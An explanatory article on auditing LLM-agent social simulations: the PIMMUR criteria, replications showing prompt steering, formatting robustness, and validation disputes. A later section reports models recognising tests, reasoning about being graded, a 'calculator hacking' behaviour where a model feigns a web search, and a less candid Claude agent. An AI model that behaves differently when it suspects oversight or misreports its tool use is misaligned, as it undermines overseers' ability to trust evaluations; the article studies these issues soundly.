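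A simulation can rank experimental effects correctly and still get their sizes badly wrong. In the five psychology experiments that Park and colleagues ran with both people and agents, the combined agents' effects had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, but they were typically 4.9 times too large. With the demographic prompt, they were typically 8.2 times too large. The number of participants a study needs rises with the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on the combined agents to plan a trial could recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

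## Audits of simulations and tests of whether their results carry over

A simulated town could have the right share of unpaid debts only because its designer wrote in the prompt that some residents don't repay their loans. Comparing the town with real bank records would not reveal this. Auditors therefore examine a study's prompts and design as well as its results, and other researchers change the design to see whether the results hold.

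### Six criteria and 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (September 2026 version) audits 576 separate studies described in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026, found by searching four databases. It judges each study by six criteria, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure | Studies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | Agents choosing friends differ only in name and popularity | 85.4% |
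| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | A lone agent reads that ten invented peers chose option A | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of the past | Each agent rephrases one message and never acts again | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour under study | Agents in a study of fake news have orders to favour what they already believe | 46.7% |
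| Unawareness | Models can't tell from the instructions what the study tests | The prompt sets out a textbook experiment almost word for word | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | Researchers compare the results only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six criteria, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The combined pass rate is lower than the separate rates because a study must meet every criterion. If the criteria were independent of one another, the rates in the table would imply that about 4% of studies met all six. On the other hand, the auditors excluded missing information from their calculations, and some of the criteria are easy to meet. A study passes Profile even if its agents have only an assigned role, which doesn't guarantee that they behave differently from one another.

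Minimal-Control allows researchers to make agents selfish when studying how selfish people play a game, but not when studying how people in general play it. To apply this rule, the auditors asked six current models whether each study's prompt steered agents towards the result. The models flagged an average of 50.6% of the prompts, with GPT-5.6 Terra flagging 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. Their agreement with human judges on 33 simulations was moderate (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49), partly because the models often misclassified ordinary personality traits as steering. The true share of steering prompts could therefore be well below half.

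### Towns, hidden-role games and deception

All the studies in the three groups below passed Profile, Interaction and Memory. They differ on the other criteria.

| Kind of study | Number | Pass Minimal-Control | Pass Unawareness | Pass Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended societies | 10 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Hidden-role games | 18 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Deception, manipulation and broken trust | 19 | 27.8% | 27.8% | 84.2% |

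These percentages come from very few studies. The 87.5% is seven out of eight, and the 6.7% is one out of 15. Open-ended societies probably do well on Unawareness because they have no single hypothesis for agents to guess. A resident could still realise that the town is artificial, especially if a tool description mentions "your character", as one does in Emergence World.

The criteria are meant for claims about human society. The auditors say the criteria don't apply to studies that are only about how a group of machines behaves, but their sample seems to include some of these studies. One of their examples of an open-ended society is Moltbook, and researchers can report what agents post there without any human data. Steering and recognition are also not a problem when a researcher only wants to rank models as Werewolf players.

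### Does recognition rise with newer models?

Experiment recognition is a model's ability to tell from its instructions what a study is testing. The auditors gave the six models each study's instructions, then told them to forget those instructions and name the social phenomenon under study. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. They recognised about 95% of bargaining games but only 8% of studies of crowd movement.

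People who know what an experiment is about can also behave differently. The audit cites a 1991 study by Carter and Irons in which economics students were more likely than others to play as economic theory predicts. It also cites Barrie and Törnberg (2025), who found that models often recognise coordination games as experiments. The naming game is a coordination game, so some of those populations may have agreed on a letter partly because the model identified the game as one in which players are supposed to agree.

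An earlier pilot review found a recognition rate of 50.8%. The auditors attribute the 14-point increase since then to more capable models, but the papers also changed. The pilot used five older models on 39 papers, all comparing simulations with human social behaviour. Because recognition varies so much by subject, a different mix of subjects could easily move the average by that amount. The newer models may also have been trained on some of the audited papers, which would raise recognition without any gain in reasoning. Running the six new models on the 39 old papers would help show how much of the increase came from the change of papers, but the auditors report no such test.

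A model that can name an experiment when asked may not reason about it while playing. Some clearly do, since agents in one of the repeated experiments cited the relevant theory in their reasoning. The auditors suggest trying models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, because those texts shouldn't describe later experiments. But the texts wouldn't cover social media either, so such a model would be a poor choice for many of the studies in the audit.

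### Five experiments, repeated

The auditors then repeated five published experiments. They chose papers that had released all their code, claimed that their simulations resembled human behaviour, and failed either Minimal-Control or Unawareness.

In the fake news experiment, 30 agents talk for 20 rounds after two of them have received a false story. The original researchers reported that belief spread much as it does among people. But in their prompt, they wrote that humans show confirmation bias (a preference for information that fits their existing beliefs) and told agents to do the same. When the auditors deleted this instruction, the share of agents who believed the story at the end fell from 56% to 33%. The difference persisted when they reworded the prompts, although it shrank from 23 percentage points to 16.

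The second experiment concerned social balance, the theory that people avoid situations such as being friends with two enemies. In the original study, three agents knew exactly who liked whom, and each had to say whether its opinion of another would now be positive or negative. The study reported that balanced relationships emerged. When the auditors gave the agents personalities and made them work out the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced outcomes fell from 61% to 34%. Conversation alone made almost no difference, so most of the fall came from the personalities and from hiding the theory. However, hiding the theory also meant hiding the relationships, which the agents needed to know in order to balance them.

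The auditors write that balance "vanishes", which is too strong. By their definition, only 5 of the 64 possible starting states (8%) are balanced, so 34% is still a large increase. Friendliness might explain the increase, because three mutual friends count as balanced.

In the telephone game, 15 agents pass a message down a line. The original chains preserved the meaning fairly well, but the prompt had told agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the meaning drifted faster. The auditors found no significant difference between agents without the instruction and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. That doesn't prove the two groups behaved alike, since the result was close to the usual threshold for significance ($P = 0.079$).

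The herd experiment tested whether an agent abandons its answer to a multiple-choice question when others disagree. In the original version, a single agent read a list of other agents' supposed answers. In the new version, it talked to agents who argued for a particular answer, and it changed its mind less often. The odds of switching were 1.54 times as high in the original version as in the new one. If half of the agents had switched in the original version, about 39% would have switched in the new one.

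The result on network growth held up in the audit. In this simulation, agents join a network one at a time and choose up to three friends. Originally, each newcomer saw how many friends every member had, and a few agents became extremely popular, as happens in many human networks. The auditors hid these numbers and had each newcomer talk to every existing member before choosing. The distribution of friend counts was statistically indistinguishable from the original one. Building a network of 300 agents this way takes about 45,000 conversations, and building one of the original size, 2,500 agents, would have taken more than three million.

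The repeated experiments show that a single sentence in a prompt can produce much of a reported effect. They can't show how often this happens across the 576 studies, because the auditors deliberately chose studies with a known fault. Where the auditors name the models used, they are old ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

### Changes that ought to make no difference

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested prompt changes that should not alter the meaning. Two agents, both described as a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

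GPT-5.2 agents described in a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those described in a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek would have revealed almost no effect of layout.

Describing the game in moral terms also increased cooperation. Presenting the same past rounds in a different format usually changed cooperation by less than ten points. This is consistent with the large effects of memory in *The Memory Curse*, where agents saw more rounds or different ones.

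A result isn't necessarily faulty because it depends on changes to the social situation itself. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted to their neighbours in a network. When Ye and colleagues placed like-minded agents next to one another slightly more often, the weighted share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. Real networks also differ in this way, so the finding limits the claim to certain networks. If a formatting change, such as using a bulleted list, had produced the same shift, it would have cast doubt on the claim itself.

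### The dispute over validation

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) explain that critics have long faulted agent-based models for having unrealistic agents and results that are hard to validate. Language models could make the agents more realistic. After reviewing the field, however, Larooij and Törnberg conclude that researchers still pay too little attention to validation, and that language models may make validation harder because it is hard to determine why they act as they do.

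Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, focus on the lack of variety among agents, which they call the "average persona". In a game where players choose a number, GPT-4 and people both favoured 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose the numbers in between much less often. Most of the 21 studies in a review compared their results with real data, but fewer than half measured variety. Most of those that did found less variety among agents than among people.

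Some questions can be studied without varied agents. Schelling's model, for example, produces segregated neighbourhoods even when all the agents have the same preferences. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers whose agents vary too little claim only broad patterns, such as whether opinions split into camps, and not predict size or timing. They also warn that a model may reproduce a past event because its training data described it. This could have affected the results when OASIS repeated a 2013 herding experiment.

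A more basic objection comes from Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*. They imagine rebuilding the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads, with language-model agents. In the original, the share of the population that adopts the product at time $t$ is

$$f(t) = [p + q\,F(t)]\,[1 - F(t)]$$

where $F(t)$ is the share that already has it, $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ is the influence of other people. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.15$, 1% of people adopt it in the first year, and the rate rises to 4.25% a year once half of them have it. Anyone can see why, because there are only two influences.

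Suppose that Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them, discuss the product once a year. A chat lasting a few minutes has to stand for a year of changing opinions. The researcher tells them to stick to the product, because a chat about the weather would use up the year without affecting their opinions of it. But if the researcher also tells them to count how many friends have bought it, they are following the simple rule again and don't need to talk. Stony should be hard but not impossible to persuade, yet he may give in at once if Novy falsely reminds him how impressed he was last week. The researcher ends up with a lot of dialogue but understands less than before about why the product spread.

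If this argument is right, we would expect the steering that the PIMMUR audit found, because researchers who need a clear result from talkative agents are tempted to write it into the prompt. But the argument is weaker for simulations in which language matters. Zeng and colleagues accept that language models suit situations that have a natural timescale and stable roles, and where what people say is of interest. A negotiation between Oskar and Ruth over one loan would qualify. So would most studies of AI agents for their own sake, because real AI agents talk to one another in sentences.

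People who build simulations have mostly responded to these criticisms by adding checks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), for example, cites the criticisms as the reason for its design, which combines established methods for validating simulations with tests of whether the language-model actors behave coherently. It also cites a proposal to let language models make some decisions and leave the rest to written rules. Ye and colleagues answer the complaint that such checks are too burdensome by asking for fewer when a study only suggests an idea and the most when it recommends a policy. These checks do not make the simulations as clear as the Bass model, but they let readers tell which results depend on formatting such as a bulleted list.

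### From simulated conduct to real conduct

A company that tests its agents in a simulated town needs to know whether they will behave the same way when deployed. OpenAI studied a similar question for its chatbots in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had a new model write that reply instead. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new replies and compared the rates with those in real conversations after the new model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

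When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with a standard test made of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the standard test 54%. Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were on average about as accurate as assuming that the rates had not changed from the previous model.

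The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, rather than to changes in what users asked. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

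For agents that use many tools, the researchers had a second language model invent the result of each command, much as Concordia's Game Master does. A judging model then had to pick the real session from a pair. It chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time when the second model had no help. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the second model could consult resources that the designer of an imaginary town would not have: the original session, the actual code, past results and read-only network services.

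The method also made the simulated conversations look less like tests. A detector running on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended), the model reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62–76% of sessions. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations and a similarly small share of simulated ones.

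These numbers show that models can usually tell a traditional test from real use, but not how a model would have acted if it had believed the opposite. The conversations differed in content as well as in realism, so comparing misbehaviour between them can't isolate the effect of belief. A model's not mentioning a test also isn't good evidence that it believes the situation is real. *Propensity Inference* (2026) searched agents' transcripts for unprompted suspicion of a test and, after checking by hand, found no clear case in any model except Claude. The other models may have had no suspicions, or may not have written them down.

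To test whether agents behave differently when they believe a task is real, an experiment would keep the task fixed and vary only the evidence that it is real. Two groups of agents could run the same market, one with a notice that credits are play money and the other with convincing records of payments to customers. The researcher would then ask each agent, in a separate session, whether it had thought the money was real, and compare thefts between the groups. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether Claude Sonnet 5 was more candid with customers than about the death room partly because it treated the customer work as a job and the death room as a game.

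Even a perfect forecast of single replies would leave out much of what happens in a simulated society. Williams and colleagues simulate one reply to one user, so their results provide little evidence about grudges that build up in memory or cheating that spreads between agents.

### A worked checklist

Suppose a researcher simulates a town of 20 residents who lend one another money. In half of the runs, a notice board in the square lists everyone's unpaid debts. Residents repay 60% of their debts on time without the board and 75% with it. Their character prompts say that they care what the neighbours think, so the researcher claims that public shame makes them repay. All these figures are invented.

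The first thing to settle is the number of runs. Residents of one town influence one another, so each run counts as one observation, however many loans it contains. If repayment varies between runs with a standard deviation $s$ of 12 points, and the researcher makes $n$ runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With one run of each version, as in the published results of Emergence World, the standard error of the difference between versions is 17 points, so a difference of 15 points could easily be due to chance. With 30 runs of each, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the true difference probably lies between 9 and 21 points. The remaining checks also use 30 runs per version.

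| Check | What the researcher changes | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| No-character control | Removes the character prompts and keeps the debts and the board | The board still adds 14 points |
| Swapped models | Repeats the experiment with three other companies' models | The board adds 12 points with one and 1 with another; residents on the third repay 99% either way |
| Reworded prompts | Uses a list, a table, and a version without the phrase "so that neighbours can hold debtors to account" | The board adds between 12 and 17 points |
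| Altered memory | Removes the board and always copies a resident's own unpaid loans into the prompt | Repayment is 73% |

In the control, which MicroVerse still lacks, residents with no instruction to care about the neighbours respond to the board just as strongly. This result rules out the researcher's explanation in its original form. It does not rule out the general idea, because the model might still have learned from its training text that people dislike public shame.

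The claim holds for only two of the four models. One model repays nearly everything, which leaves almost no room for the board to increase repayment, so its results can't show whether the board has an effect. Rewording the prompts changes the results little, which is reassuring, particularly for the version without the leading phrase.

The test that alters memory casts the most doubt on shame as the reason residents repay. They repay almost as much when the program privately reminds them of their debts as when the whole town can read about them on the board. The two-point difference is smaller than its standard error. Oskar seems to have failed to repay Ruth because the record of the loan never reached his prompt until the board added it.

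The researcher can now say that reminding residents of their debts makes them repay more with two of the four models, and that there is no good evidence that publicity adds anything. To make a claim about human borrowers, the researcher would also need repayment records from real towns with and without such a board. The full set of checks takes 510 runs, including the original 60. If that is too many, the 30 runs that test the memory are the best ones to start with, because they address the most likely rival explanation.
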